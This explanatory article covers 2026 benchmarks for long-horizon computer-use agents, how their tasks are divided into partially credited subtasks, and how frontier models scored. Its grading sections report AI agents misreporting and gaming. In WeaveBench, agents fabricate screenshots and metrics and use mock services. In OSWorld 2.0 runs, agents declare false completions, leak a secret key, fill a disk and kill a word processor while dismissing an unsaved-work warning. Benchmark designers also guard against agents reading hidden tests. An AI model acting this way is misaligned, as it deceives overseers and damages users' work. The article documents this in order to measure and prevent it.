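# Partial-credit benchmarks for long-horizon AI agents, and what low pass rates show about planning

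## Hour-long agent tasks and the ways to grade them

A benchmark for AI agents is a fixed set of computer tasks, each with a starting state, an instruction and a way to check the result. Researchers use benchmarks to compare models and track their progress. For years most of the tasks were short, and an agent either passed or failed each one. In 2026 two research groups published Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench and OSWorld 2.0, benchmarks whose tasks can take an hour or more of work and give partial credit for completing separate parts. Even strong models finish only a minority of these tasks, though they often complete a large part of one. Researchers disagree about what to conclude from these results.

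### The agent and the software around it

An agent here is a large language model that operates a computer instead of only answering in text. It works in a loop, which *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes for desktop tasks. The model receives the user's instruction and an observation, such as a screenshot, and produces an action, such as a click at a certain point or a key combination. The action changes the computer's state, and the next observation comes from that new state. The loop stops when the model outputs a special action meaning that the task is done or impossible, or when the run reaches its maximum number of steps. In a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands, the observations are text and the actions are mostly commands.

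A model works on these tasks through an agent harness, the program that passes it observations, runs its commands and manages how much of the earlier work stays in its context, the text it can take into account at one time. Harnesses affect scores. On the leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of terminal tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in OpenAI's own harness, Codex CLI, and 78.2% in Terminus 2, a harness from the benchmark's developers. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the gap between Claude Code and Terminus 2 is 2.7 points, which is close to the margin of error. A score therefore reflects both the model and the harness, and a small difference between two entries may have little to do with the models.

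Every run also has a limit on minutes, steps or tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Xie and colleagues allowed 15 steps per task in 2024. OSWorld 2.0 allows 500 in its main results, and Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench gives the agent 90 minutes. A low limit can make a score understate an agent's ability. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official results for a repaired edition of the first OSWorld, lists OpenAI's o3 at 9.1% with 15 steps, 17.2% with 50 and 23.0% with 100. More steps do not always help. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% with 50 steps and 41.4% with 100.

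A run's trajectory is the full record of what the agent saw, did and wrote. Researchers read trajectories to find out why a run failed, but the score usually comes from a grader that runs afterward and inspects what the agent left behind, such as files, database entries or a form in a web portal. The grader is normally an ordinary program, though a second language model sometimes handles checks that are hard to program, like whether an email suits its context. Because this kind of grader checks the final state, it accepts any route to the right result.

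### A climate pipeline and an expense claim

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) includes a task in which the agent has to repair a broken climate-data pipeline. The pipeline is a set of programs that read NetCDF files, a common format for scientific data on a grid, and compute measures of heatwaves, rainfall, drought and other anomalies. The agent gets a written instruction, the faulty project and a terminal. It has to read the code, run it, check the output, decide what is probably wrong, make a change and run it again, perhaps hundreds of times.

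A few visible tests check that the commands work and that the output files have the right format, but most of the credit depends on hidden tests with harder inputs. Li and colleagues mention renamed fields, missing values and unfamiliar conventions for coordinates and time when describing the benchmark's repair tasks in general. An agent could fix every visible error and still leave a pipeline that misreads a new dataset.

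*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) opens with a desktop office task, a travel reimbursement claim in a system named ExpenseFlow. The agent has to follow a PDF guide to the company's rules and fill in an old-fashioned web portal. The amounts are in messy receipts, and the supporting evidence is split between an email account and bank records. The form also requires personal details missing from the instruction, which the agent can find in an earlier expense report. While the agent works, a new email can arrive that changes what the claim should contain. Some of the evidence conflicts, so the agent should ask the user (played by a language model with a limited set of facts) before reviewing and submitting the claim.

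Few of these steps would be hard on their own, but each depends on earlier ones. If the agent records a wrong figure from the third receipt, that error will still be in the form it submits.

### How short tasks stopped being informative

The tasks in the first OSWorld were much smaller. Xie and colleagues collected 369 of them, in programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. Computer science students who had not seen the tasks or used the software before took a median of 112 seconds per task and completed 72.36% correctly. The best model of the time, GPT-4 working from a text description of the screen, completed 12.24%. Agents had trouble operating a computer at all. They clicked in the wrong place, repeated actions that had not worked and knew little about the programs.

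That trouble has largely gone. In July 2025, XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* page announced OSWorld-Verified, which repaired faulty tasks and included new model results. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9%, the highest in that first batch among general-purpose models run without an additional framework. In June 2026, Yuan and colleagues reported 83.5% for Claude Opus 4.8. By August, according to Yutori, Claude Fable 5 had reached 86.0%, and a system from Intelligence Indeed that can also act by writing code had reached 90.2%.

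All three are above the students' 72.36%, but the comparison is loose because the students were new to the software and worked on the tasks before the repairs. Most entries also come from a single run, so a gap of two or three points between models means little.

Benchmarks for terminal work followed the same course. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks in areas such as software engineering, system administration and security, and Li and colleagues note that most agent runs on it end in under 20 minutes. Version 2.1 corrected 28 of the tasks. According to Snorkel AI, some had depended on outside software that later changed, some had budgets too small for a valid solution to finish, and others had instructions that did not match the tests. After the corrections, each task had been solved by at least one agent. GPT-6 Astra led the official ranking in September 2026 with 87.4%. By November, Claude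 Fable 5.1 had scored 91.4% in separate runs by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, published as *Terminal-Bench 2.1 Benchmark*.

Scores this close to the ceiling make a benchmark less useful for comparing models. The Terminal-Bench team gave this as a reason for building the harder version 3.0, since many tasks had become saturated and the leading entries had similar scores. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were 4.9 points apart on version 2.1. On version 3.0, with 74 more difficult tasks, they were 12.7 points apart, and Fable 5's score fell from 83.8% to 33.8%. The team still graded each attempt as a pass or a fail. Harder tasks were enough to separate the models again, so partial credit needs some other justification.

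Yuan and colleagues also argued that high scores on short tasks overstate what agents can do at work. Tasks in the first OSWorld involve an average of 1.35 applications or services and took agents about 30 steps. The 108 tasks in OSWorld 2.0 involve an average of 2.44, and Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls (single actions sent to the computer) for each. People take a median of about 1.6 hours per task, about 48 times the roughly two minutes for the original tasks. Yuan and colleagues excluded tasks that were long only because they repeated one operation or combined unrelated ones.

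The two benchmarks measure task length differently. For OSWorld 2.0, two annotators independently timed each task and gave a range, such as two to five hours. Yuan and colleagues took the midpoint of each range and then the geometric mean of the two midpoints, so midpoints of 90 and 210 minutes would give about 137 minutes. The times are therefore coarse, and they refer to a skilled user, whereas the students' 112 seconds came from people using the software for the first time. Li and colleagues report what agents used, which averaged 88.9 minutes and 9.8 million tokens per run. Most runs had a 90-minute limit, so the 88.9-minute average mainly reflects that limit.

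### Turning unfinished runs into a number

Recording only a pass or a fail loses little information on a short task. The first OSWorld's reward function allowed fractional credit for a partly achieved goal, but Yuan and colleagues describe its scoring as binary and consider that too coarse for long tasks. Under binary scoring, an agent that fills in an entire expense claim but gets one field wrong would receive the same zero as an agent that never opens the portal.

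Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench and OSWorld 2.0 therefore give each run a partial score from 0 to 1, which is the weighted share of subtask credit it earned. A subtask, called a checkpoint in OSWorld 2.0, is any separately scored part of a task. Different ways of combining the partial scores from a whole benchmark can give very different impressions of the same agent. Suppose an agent attempts four tasks and earns partial scores of 1.00, 0.96, 0.80 and 0.10.

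| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strict pass rate | Tasks with every subtask fully satisfied | 25% |
| Soft pass rate, threshold 0.95 | Tasks with a partial score of at least 0.95 | 50% |
| Mean partial score | The average of the four scores | 0.715 |

The run that scored 0.80 does not count as a pass in either pass rate. It is a near-miss, the usual term here for a partial score of at least 0.75 but below 0.95. If the agent ended the run itself, as though the work were complete, the run is also a false finish.

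The mean has its own weakness because it doesn't show how the credit is spread across tasks. An agent that completes half of its tasks and makes no progress on the rest has a mean of 0.5, and so does one that gets halfway through every task without finishing any. Someone who wanted to hand over expense claims would find the first agent useful at least some of the time.

Published results use other names for these measures. Yuan and colleagues use "binary completion" for the strict pass rate, which requires every checkpoint of a task to pass. Epoch AI, a research organisation that republishes the scores, calls it "binary accuracy". "Pass@1" is the share of tasks that an agent passes when it gets one attempt at each. The term doesn't specify what counts as a pass, so anyone comparing pass@1 across benchmarks has to check the threshold. Li and colleagues set it at a partial score of 0.95, which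 makes their headline pass@1 a soft pass rate. They also report results with a threshold of 1.0, which lowers the figure for their best-scoring model, Grok 4.5, from 28.3% to 19.6%.

### What a low pass rate leaves open

In the first published results for OSWorld 2.0, the best agent completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a mean partial score of 54.8%. Whether unfinished work should earn credit may depend on who is using the score. A company cannot pay out a claim that is four-fifths correct, and somebody has to find the error. But a developer comparing a new model with the last one learns very little if both score zero.

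A low pass rate does not by itself show that agents cannot plan, though it is often read that way. Planning here means choosing the steps toward a goal, putting them in a workable order and revising them when circumstances change. Descriptions of the benchmarks encourage the planning explanation, sometimes with little basis. Epoch AI's *OSWorld* page uses the phrase "long-horizon planning" for the original benchmark, where the median task took a person less than two minutes. Li and colleagues write that their tasks stress "long-horizon planning, long-context management, and iterative debugging". Those are at least three different abilities, and a failed run could reflect a lack of any one of them.

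A low strict pass rate could also reflect ordinary slips. Tasks in OSWorld 2.0 have about 27 checkpoints on average. If an agent had a 95% chance of satisfying each checkpoint, independently of the others, it would satisfy all 27 only about a quarter of the time (0.95^27 ≈ 0.25). Real checkpoints are not independent, because one early mistake can spoil several of them, and actual partial scores are far below 95%. Still, the arithmetic shows that an agent with a good plan can have a low strict pass rate. Finding out whether planning is the weak point requires records of where runs go wrong and experiments in which the agent is given the plan.

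## How a long task is divided into graded subtasks

To give partial credit, benchmark developers have to decide which parts of a task to score, how to check each part and how much it should count. Different reasonable choices can give the same run quite different scores. Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench (LHTB) and OSWorld 2.0 grade the state an agent leaves behind. Two other benchmarks from 2026, WindowsWorld and WeaveBench, also use the record of how the agent reached that state.

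### A terminal task, from container to score

Each LHTB task runs in a container, an isolated computing environment that starts from the same state every time and holds the code, data and tools the agent needs. The written instruction is the only specification the agent sees. Li and colleagues also prepare a reference solution or a simulator for grading.

Many of the tasks ask the agent to repair something, like the climate pipeline described earlier. For these, the developers build a complete but deliberately broken project, a weak baseline program and an official solution. The official solution must score 1.0 on every hidden test. This guards against impossible tasks, but it doesn't show that an agent could get full marks from the instruction alone, because the solution's writers could also know the tests. Li and colleagues generated 120 candidate tasks and kept 46, after adjusting the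 difficulty with trial runs of one model.

When the run ends, a grader inside the container checks files, program outputs, test results and responses from any simulator. The grader is deterministic, so the same final state always gets the same score. An agent's account of its progress does not affect the score.

The grader gives each subtask a score r between 0 and 1, and each subtask has a weight w. The partial score R for the whole task is the weighted average:

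R = Σ(w × r) / Σw

The weights are equal by default, though the developers give the final goal more weight when they think a task needs it. Three kinds of check produce the subtask scores.

A binary check gives 1 or 0. It might test whether a program's unit tests all pass, or whether a service responds on the expected network port.

A continuous check gives credit for getting close. If the agent has to reproduce a published measurement, a result within a set tolerance can earn 1.0, and the score falls linearly to 0 as the error grows beyond that. For example, when a task gives full credit for errors of up to 1 point and none for errors of 11 points or more, an error of 5 points would earn 0.6.

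Some subtasks combine many episodes, such as the levels of a game or a series of repeated audits. The score can be the share of levels the agent solves or its average reward across them, so one lucky success adds little to the score. For the number puzzle 2048 and for Super Mario Bros, the grader replays the agent's recorded moves in a fresh copy of the game, so changing the score on the screen would not affect the grade.

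### What it takes to reach 0.95

In one invented task, the agent has to reproduce a scientific experiment and make the method work on new data. The task has five subtasks, and the last counts double.

| Subtask | Weight | Score in run A | Score in run B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software installs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The data load correctly | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The main result matches the published one | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
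| The output file is valid | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The method works on new data | 2 | 0 | 0.9 |
| **Partial score R** | | **0.60** | **0.90** |

Run A earns 3.6 of the 6 available points, so R = 0.6. Run B does much better on the final goal and earns 5.4 points, so R = 0.9. Both runs fail under LHTB's threshold of 0.95. Even a perfect score on the last subtask would bring run B only to 5.6 points, or about 0.93. To pass, the agent would also have to get its main result close enough to the published one to raise that score from 0.6 to at least 0.7.

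A run can lose up to 5% of the total weight and still meet a threshold of 0.95. With equal weights, one failed binary check removes more than that unless the task has at least 20 subtasks. Li and colleagues describe a small set of subtasks per task, so runs that pass without full credit probably have a slight shortfall on a continuous check much more often than a missing piece of work. In practice, the soft threshold is fairly close to a strict standard.

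The agent also can't see the tests that carry most of the credit. The grader generates them when it runs. Depending on the task, they may contain nested file lists, compressed data, added noise, or rotated or cropped images. An agent that hardcodes the expected answers will do badly on these tests.

Hiding some tests from the agent protects the benchmark against shallow solutions, but it also makes a false finish harder to interpret. An agent can pass every test available to it, stop, and receive 0.8. That score doesn't show whether the agent tested its work too little or the instruction gave it little reason to expect the cases it failed.

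### Withheld scenarios and repeated grading

Writing such tasks by hand is slow. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 46 original tasks, with repairs, and adds 31 more. One new task is about optimization. The other 30 are reconstruction tasks, in which the agent has to work out from examples how a program behaves and write a new program that does the same.

The developers begin with a working scientific or engineering program and choose settings that change its behavior. They run the program under different combinations of these settings, called scenarios. The agent gets the inputs and outputs of six scenarios, and the developers withhold three for grading. One task uses nginx, a web server with rules about which part of its configuration handles a request. The agent sees a record of requests and has to reproduce the order in which the rules apply. Other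 tasks use laser scans of terrain, chemical reactions or simulated room acoustics. Memorizing the six public scenarios doesn't help, because the agent's program has to be right on the three withheld ones.

The grader, which the developers call a verifier, originally marked these tasks only as pass or fail. LHTB 2.0 instead uses a six-stage ladder, the same for all reconstruction tasks, to turn the verifier's evidence into a partial score. Across the 30 tasks, the average score was 0.221 with binary scoring and 0.653 with the ladder. If every passing run also got full credit on the ladder, the failed runs must have averaged about 0.55.

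Li and colleagues conclude that binary scoring discards a lot of progress. How much it discards depends on what the lower stages require, but the paper does not define the six stages one by one. If an agent can reach a stage by writing a program that runs without errors, reaching it would be little evidence that the agent had understood the original, whereas a correct answer on a withheld scenario would be much stronger evidence. The large gap between 0.221 and 0.653 is therefore hard to interpret without looking at the graders.

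Version 2.0 also extends the time limit from 90 minutes to three hours and runs the verifier every 30 minutes. Grading during a run could leave hidden test data in the container when the agent resumes, so Li and colleagues separate the verifier from the agent's processes and delete its logs before the agent continues. They also search successful trajectories for signs that the agent opened hidden files.

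Scoring a run repeatedly shows when an agent makes progress and then loses it. In 65 runs, the final score was more than 0.05 below the score at 30 or 60 minutes. Most of these runs were games or puzzles, where a later move can ruin a good position. Grading only at the end would have missed the earlier progress.

The harness now also checks the work when an agent declares a task complete. If the work fails, the agent is told that something is still wrong and the run continues, whereas in the first version a mistaken claim ended the run. A real user might not notice the error for days. Some of any improvement between the two versions could come from this feedback or from the longer limit, even for the same model.

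### Checkpoints on a desktop

OSWorld 2.0 divides each task more finely, into an average of 27.25 checkpoints, which the agent can satisfy in any order. For an expense claim, for example, it could collect all the receipts first or attach each one while filling in the form.

Yuan and colleagues built 31 websites that stand in for services such as email, banking and team chat. Each site stores its contents as structured data so that a program can check the final state. Before a run, the setup loads the starting messages, accounts and records. Afterward, the grader reads the data and any files the agent uploaded. It can then compare an amount entered in a form with the correct one without interpreting a screenshot.

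When a result is hard to check with a program, a language model answers a checklist of yes-or-no questions about it. Model judges account for 11.53% of the total score across the benchmark and no more than half of the score on any task. Yuan and colleagues compared the judges with human labels on states from 20 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they use in the evaluation, matched the human labels on 98.5% of checkpoints, while the other judges matched them on 93.0% to 94.9%.

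That error rate has little effect on an average score and somewhat more on a strict pass. If all checkpoints had equal weight, a model would grade about three of them in a typical task. If each of those grades had an independent 1.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 5%. This figure is rough because some tasks rely heavily on model judges and others don't use them at all.

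In ten of the tasks, new information arrives while the agent is working. In one, the agent must prepare a purchase order under rules that a manager has posted in a chat channel. A later message makes an exception for one item, and another raises the hardware budget and changes the approved supplier. An agent that read the channel only at the start can follow its plan perfectly and still submit the wrong order. The agent loses credit for listing the wrong supplier, and the checkpoints do not show whether the cause was an outdated plan or carelessness.

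Six tasks require the agent to ask the simulated user for help. In one, a visa application, the financial certificate on file shows $12,000, but the program costs $18,000. The agent should notice the shortfall and request a new certificate before submitting anything. Human reviewers checked the simulated user's replies in advance and found them all reasonable when Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the user.

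More checkpoints create more chances for grading errors, so Yuan and colleagues review each task in three stages. First, a coding agent writes tests for the scoring rules. Two people then independently complete the whole task and check that the instruction is solvable, the checkpoints cover the main work and the weights are balanced. Finally, several strong agents attempt the task, and the developers read the trajectories to find solutions they had not expected. They remove any task that remains ambiguous or infeasible.

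The reviewers check whether a grader gives credit for work that doesn't satisfy the request, or a zero for an acceptable answer. For example, if a task asks for the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the points along the way, a driving route could pass. An acceptable answer might get a zero because the agent formatted a date differently. The developers loosen checks to accept harmless differences, or tighten the instruction if there are too many valid answers to anticipate. Each fix makes the opposite error a little more likely, which is one reason to test the graders on real runs.

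### When the route matters

Grading only the final state lets an agent complete the task by any method. This is usually an advantage, but an agent can reach the right result in a way its user would object to. In one OSWorld 2.0 run, an agent uploaded a software project as requested but exposed a secret access key with it. In another, the agent saw that the computer had about 398 MB of free space and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which filled the disk.

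Yuan and colleagues run separate checks for such side effects on some tasks and report the results separately from the main score. They also reviewed two models' trajectories for unsafe behavior. GPT-5.5 bypassed the visible interface in 27 of 108 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 45. This category includes forcing applications to close, changing system settings and using hidden programming interfaces. Some users would not mind a shortcut through a hidden interface, but few would want what one agent did, which was to kill the word processor and dismiss the warning about unsaved documents.

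One alternative is to score the states an agent passes through, as *WindowsWorld* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) does. Its 181 tasks cover 17 Windows applications and imitate the work of accountants, designers, system administrators and others. All but 12 of the tasks have intermediate checks, about five on average. Those 12 are impossible, and the right response is to report that they can't be done.

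WindowsWorld gives each run an intermediate score, which is the share of checks it satisfied during the run, and a separate verdict on the final result. Afterward, Qwen3-VL-Plus, a model that can read images, makes both judgments from the recorded trajectory.

One task asks the agent to crop a logo to a square, attach it to an email and send it with a given subject line. There are four intermediate checks:

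- The original image is open.
- The image is square.
- The agent has saved it as "logo_cropped.png".
- The agent has attached that file to an email with the right subject.

Only the final score checks whether the email was sent. An agent that prepares everything but doesn't send it would therefore have an intermediate score of 100% and a final score of zero. A grader that checked only for a sent email would give no credit for this work, even though a user could easily finish the job.

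The instruction in the same example never mentions the name "logo_cropped.png". If the checks are read literally, an agent that chose another name would lose half of the intermediate credit, even if it sent exactly the email the user wanted. Li and colleagues designed the checks to allow for alternative routes, and people reviewed each check to confirm that it was essential. Even with these precautions, it is evidently hard to describe the steps of a task without also prescribing how to do it.

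Because the checks follow the order of the work, they can show where a run first went wrong, which OSWorld 2.0's partial scores cannot. On the feasible tasks with several applications, 39.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's runs failed the first check. However, early failures would be more common even if the chance of failure were the same at each step, because every task has a first check and few have an eighth.

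The model judge is another source of error. Two people graded 100 tasks with 518 checks, and the judge's agreement with them was 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. Many of the disagreements were about visibility. The judge sometimes accepted an action that seemed to have worked when another window was covering the actual result, and sometimes missed a correct state that the agent reached briefly before minimizing the window. For results saved to a file, a program that opened the file would avoid both problems.

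### Judging the whole trajectory

*WeaveBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a model judge a broader role. Its 114 tasks require an agent to use both a graphical desktop and a command line, for example to find a fault on a monitoring dashboard, correct a configuration file and check the dashboard again. The agent may submit screenshots or measurements as evidence, and it can fake either.

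A new copy of the judge grades each run, using tools to open files, view images and run commands. It splits every required item into small clauses, such as one requiring a certain number of entries or a particular file format. The judge marks each clause as satisfied, partly satisfied or false, and must cite evidence for each mark. These marks produce a score for the deliverables. The judge also rates the run on eight dimensions, including authenticity of evidence, tool use, efficiency and adherence to instructions.

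A run's score in WeaveBench is the lower of two numbers, the deliverable score and the average of the eight conduct ratings, so a high value for one can't make up for a low value for the other. For example, a run with an average rating of 0.9 and a deliverable score of 0.7 gets 0.7 and fails, because the threshold is 0.8.

The judge also searches the trajectory for nine kinds of shortcut, including fake screenshots, invented metrics and mock services that stand in for real ones. If it finds one with high confidence, the whole run gets zero. The agents are told that fabrication is against the rules, and they may honestly skip an item they can't produce.

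To measure the effect, the developers rescored the runs with a judge that was given only the deliverables and did not search for shortcuts. The *WeaveBench* project page gives the results for four models. GPT-5.5's pass rate was 53.5% under the limited judge and 33.3% under the full one. Claude Opus 4.7's was 51.6% under the limited judge and 41.2% under the full one. The smallest drop among the four was 10.3 points.

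These differences change the models' ranking, with GPT-5.5 leading under one judge and Claude Opus 4.7 under the other. Both sets of scores come from a model, so the gap measures inflated scores only to the extent that the full judge is right. The developers had people confirm the shortcut patterns and audit a sample of the verdicts. The limited judge also lacked the rule that sets a run to zero, so access to the trajectory is not the only difference between the judges.

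The 20-point drop can't be assumed to hold for LHTB or OSWorld 2.0. LHTB's hidden cases already catch many invented results, because a program with fixed answers will fail on new inputs. A grader can't test a screenshot this way. The WeaveBench figures are better evidence about deliverables that a grader can't run or recompute.

Under the zero rule, an agent that does most of a task properly but fakes one screenshot gets the same score as an agent that does nothing. That may be the right result for someone deciding whether to trust an agent with unsupervised work. But the average score then combines ability with honesty, so a model's score could rise only because it had stopped faking evidence.

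### Weights and dependent subtasks

In all these benchmarks, the developers decide how much each part counts. LHTB uses equal weights unless the final goal seems to deserve more. In OSWorld 2.0, the people who write a task also write its scoring rules, and two others check the balance. WindowsWorld gives equal weight to every intermediate check, and WeaveBench to each of its eight dimensions.

Giving every subtask equal weight is still a choice that affects the score. In the invented example, run A scored 0.60 with double weight on the final goal. The same work would score 0.72 with equal weights and 0.45 with a weight of 4 on the final goal. Dividing a subtask also changes the score. If the developers replaced "the data load correctly" with three separate checks, each with a weight of 1, run A's score would rise from 0.60 to 0.70.

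A run passes strictly only if it earns full marks on every check, so the strict pass rate depends on which checks the developers include but not on their weights, as long as each weight is above zero. Mean partial scores are useful for comparing models on the same version of a benchmark, where the weights are the same for every model, but a mean of 0.5 on LHTB is not comparable to a mean of 0.5 on OSWorld 2.0.

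Dependence between subtasks can also lower the average partial score. If a task has ten equally weighted, independent subtasks, and an agent has a 90% chance of completing any subtask it can attempt, its average partial score will be 0.90. If each subtask instead requires success on the one before, the chance of completing the first is still 0.9, but the chance is 0.9^2 for the second and 0.9^10 for the tenth. The average partial score falls to about 0.59.

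Suppose a task has ten subtasks, and an agent has a 90% chance of completing each one it reaches. It completes the whole task about 35% of the time (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35), whether the subtasks are separate or each depends on the one before. Its partial score is lower when they are linked, because one failure also loses the credit for every later subtask. A benchmark with many linked subtasks will therefore tend to show lower partial scores than one with separate subtasks, even if the agents are equally good at each subtask.

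Most real tasks fall between these cases. If an agent fails three checkpoints in an expense claim, it may have made three mistakes or misread a single receipt, and someone has to read the trajectory to find out which.

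## What frontier models have scored

Scores on both benchmarks rose quickly in the second half of 2026. The best agent completed about a fifth of OSWorld 2.0's tasks in June and about two-fifths in September. Much of that rise came from better models, and the rest came from corrections that the benchmark's developers and at least one laboratory made to its tasks and graders during the same months.

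The table gives the main results in order of date. A dash means that the source gives no figure.

| Date (2026) | Benchmark and release | Model | Budget | Strict pass rate | Soft pass rate (0.95) | Mean partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | OSWorld 2.0, June release | Claude Opus 4.8 | 500 steps | 20.6% | — | 54.8% |
| June | OSWorld 2.0, June release | GPT-5.5 | 500 steps | 13.0% | — | 49.5% |
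| July | LHTB, first version of the paper | GPT-5.5 | 90 minutes | — | 15.2% | — |
| July | OSWorld 2.0, before the August release | Claude Opus 5 | 500 steps | — | — | 70.6% |
| September | OSWorld 2.0, August release with Anthropic's fixes | Claude Fable 5.1 | 500 steps | 41.7% | — | 77.9% |
| September | OSWorld 2.0, August release with Anthropic's fixes | Claude Opus 5 | 500 steps | 39.6% | — | 75.4% |
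| September | OSWorld 2.0, August release, offline subset | GPT-6 Astra | — | — | — | 72.6% |
| October | LHTB, revised version of the paper | Grok 4.5 | 90 minutes | 19.6% | 28.3% | 51% |
| October | LHTB 2.0 | GPT-6 Astra | 3 hours | 42.9% | 48.1% | 69% |
| November | OSWorld 2.1, offline subset | Claude Fable 5.2 | — | — | — | 89.3% |
| December | OSWorld 2.0 leaderboard, release not labeled | Claude Opus 5 | 500 steps | 44.3% | — | 77.7% |

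### OSWorld 2.0 from June to December

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, introduced OSWorld 2.0 on June 26. Claude Opus 4.8 got the best result in Yuan and colleagues' tests, using its maximum reasoning setting and batched tool calls, which let a model send several actions at once. GPT-5.5 leveled off at 13.0% but used less than a fifth as many tokens. Snorkel AI, a research partner of the project, publishes a leaderboard that also lists Opus 4.8 without batching, with a strict score of 18.5% and a partial score of 49.3%. GPT-5.5 had almost the same partial score, 49.5%, but finished 14 of the 108 tasks, compared with 20 for Opus 4.8.

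A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with a system card, a document describing its tests of the model. The *System Card* (2026) reports a score of 70.57%, which is almost certainly a mean partial score, although the card calls it a "first-attempt success rate". When Anthropic tested the same model again for a later card and reported both metrics, the partial score was 75.4% and the strict pass rate was 39.6%. Steel.dev, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists 55.7% for Opus 4.8 from the same July comparison as the 70.57%, so the partial score rose by about 15 points between the two models. Comparing 70.57% with June's 20.6% would wrongly suggest that completion had more than tripled in four weeks.

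In August the developers released a second version of the benchmark, with changes to tasks and grading. Anthropic used this version for the Claude Fable 5.1 system card in September, with the developers' later task fixes and its own fixes to task setup and grading scripts, which it had reported to the developers. Over five runs at maximum reasoning effort, Fable 5.1 averaged 41.7% under strict grading and 77.9% with partial credit. The older Claude Fable 5 averaged 36.1% and 72.9% under the same conditions. Both models scored zero on any task where their safety filters intervened, so the figures may slightly understate their ability.

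These numbers also indicate how far agents get on tasks they don't finish. Every strictly completed task has a partial score of 1, so Opus 4.8's unfinished tasks must have averaged about 0.43 in June: (0.548 − 0.206) / (1 − 0.206). The same calculation gives about 0.62 for Fable 5.1. Agents finished more tasks and earned more credit on the rest, although the repairs contributed to both changes.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, also published in September, reports a partial score of 72.6% for the model on the offline subset, which contains only tasks that work without internet access. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% on the same subset, and Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2%. OpenAI gave no strict pass rate for any of the three.

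Results for the newest models are more limited. Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives partial scores on the offline subset of a newer edition, OSWorld 2.1. Fable 5.2 scored highest, at 89.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 87.2%, Fable 5.1 at 83.5%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 81.5% and GPT-6 Astra at 79.5%. Strict pass rates are again missing.

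In early December, Snorkel AI's leaderboard for OSWorld 2.0 had no entry for Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or any Gemini 4 model. Opus 5 was still first with a strict pass rate of 44.3%, ahead of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 with 39.3%. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Snorkel AI's listing for Agents' Last Exam 1.1, a related benchmark of long professional workflows, with a pass rate of 47.5%, less than a percentage point ahead of Fable 5.2. The two models are probably close on this kind of work, but their strict pass rates on OSWorld 2.0 remain unknown.

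### Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench and its second version

In the July version of the LHTB paper, GPT-5.5 ranked first with a soft pass rate of 15.2%, or seven of the 46 tasks. Its score is the same in the October revision, which compares 17 models, but it now ties for second place with GPT-5.6 Sol. xAI's Grok 4.5 ranks first, with 13 tasks passed at the soft threshold and nine with full credit.

The mean soft pass rate over all 17 models is 6.4%, and the mean strict pass rate is 3.2%. These averages include many models well behind the frontier. Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 account for 27 of the 50 soft passes, and the other 14 models together had a soft pass rate of 3.6%. Ten of the 17 models had no strict passes.

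Each model attempted each task once, so one task is worth 2.2 percentage points. Grok 4.5's lead of six tasks probably reflects a real difference. Many of the lower rankings depend on a difference of one or two tasks and could easily change if the models were run again.

Li and colleagues tested 15 models on the 77 tasks in LHTB 2.0. GPT-6 Astra passed 37 tasks at the soft threshold and 33 with full credit. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32 at the soft threshold, with a mean partial score of 0.67 compared with Astra's 0.69. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came third with 17 passes. Twenty-four of the tasks were not solved by any model.

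Astra's lead comes from the 30 new reconstruction tasks, of which it passed 24 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed 18. On the other 47 tasks, nearly all from the original benchmark, Sol passed 14 and Astra passed 13. Astra's overall score of 48.1% therefore combines an 80% pass rate on the reconstruction tasks with a 28% pass rate on the rest.

The leading models on OSWorld 2.0 are Claude models, and neither version of LHTB includes any, so neither benchmark can be used to check the other's top rankings.

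### Scores that cannot be compared directly

The most common mistake is to read a partial score as the share of tasks an agent finishes. In August, *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported a "73% success rate" for Sai, an agent from Simular, and concluded that it could handle roughly three-quarters of tasks like the benchmark's without human intervention. According to Steel.dev, the 73% was Sai's partial score. Sai's strict pass rate was 28.25%, which means it left nearly three-quarters of the tasks incomplete.

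The choice of metric can also change how models rank. Epoch AI charts strict pass rates for OSWorld 2.0, while Steel.dev ranks the same benchmark by partial score. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Muse Spark 1.3 has a higher strict pass rate than Opus 5 at its second-highest reasoning setting (39.3% against 33.3%) but a lower partial score (69.6% against 73.1%).

Comparing the same metric across benchmark releases causes subtler problems. Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 55.7% on OSWorld 2.0 in Anthropic's July comparison, and Fable 5.1 had 77.9% in September. The figures suggest that repairs to the benchmark contributed roughly 4.8 points of this 22.2-point rise, because Opus 5's score rose by that much between July and September although the model had not changed. Of the remaining points, about 14.9 separate Opus 4.8 from Opus 5 in July, before the new release, and 2.5 are Fable 5.1's lead over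 Opus 5 in September.

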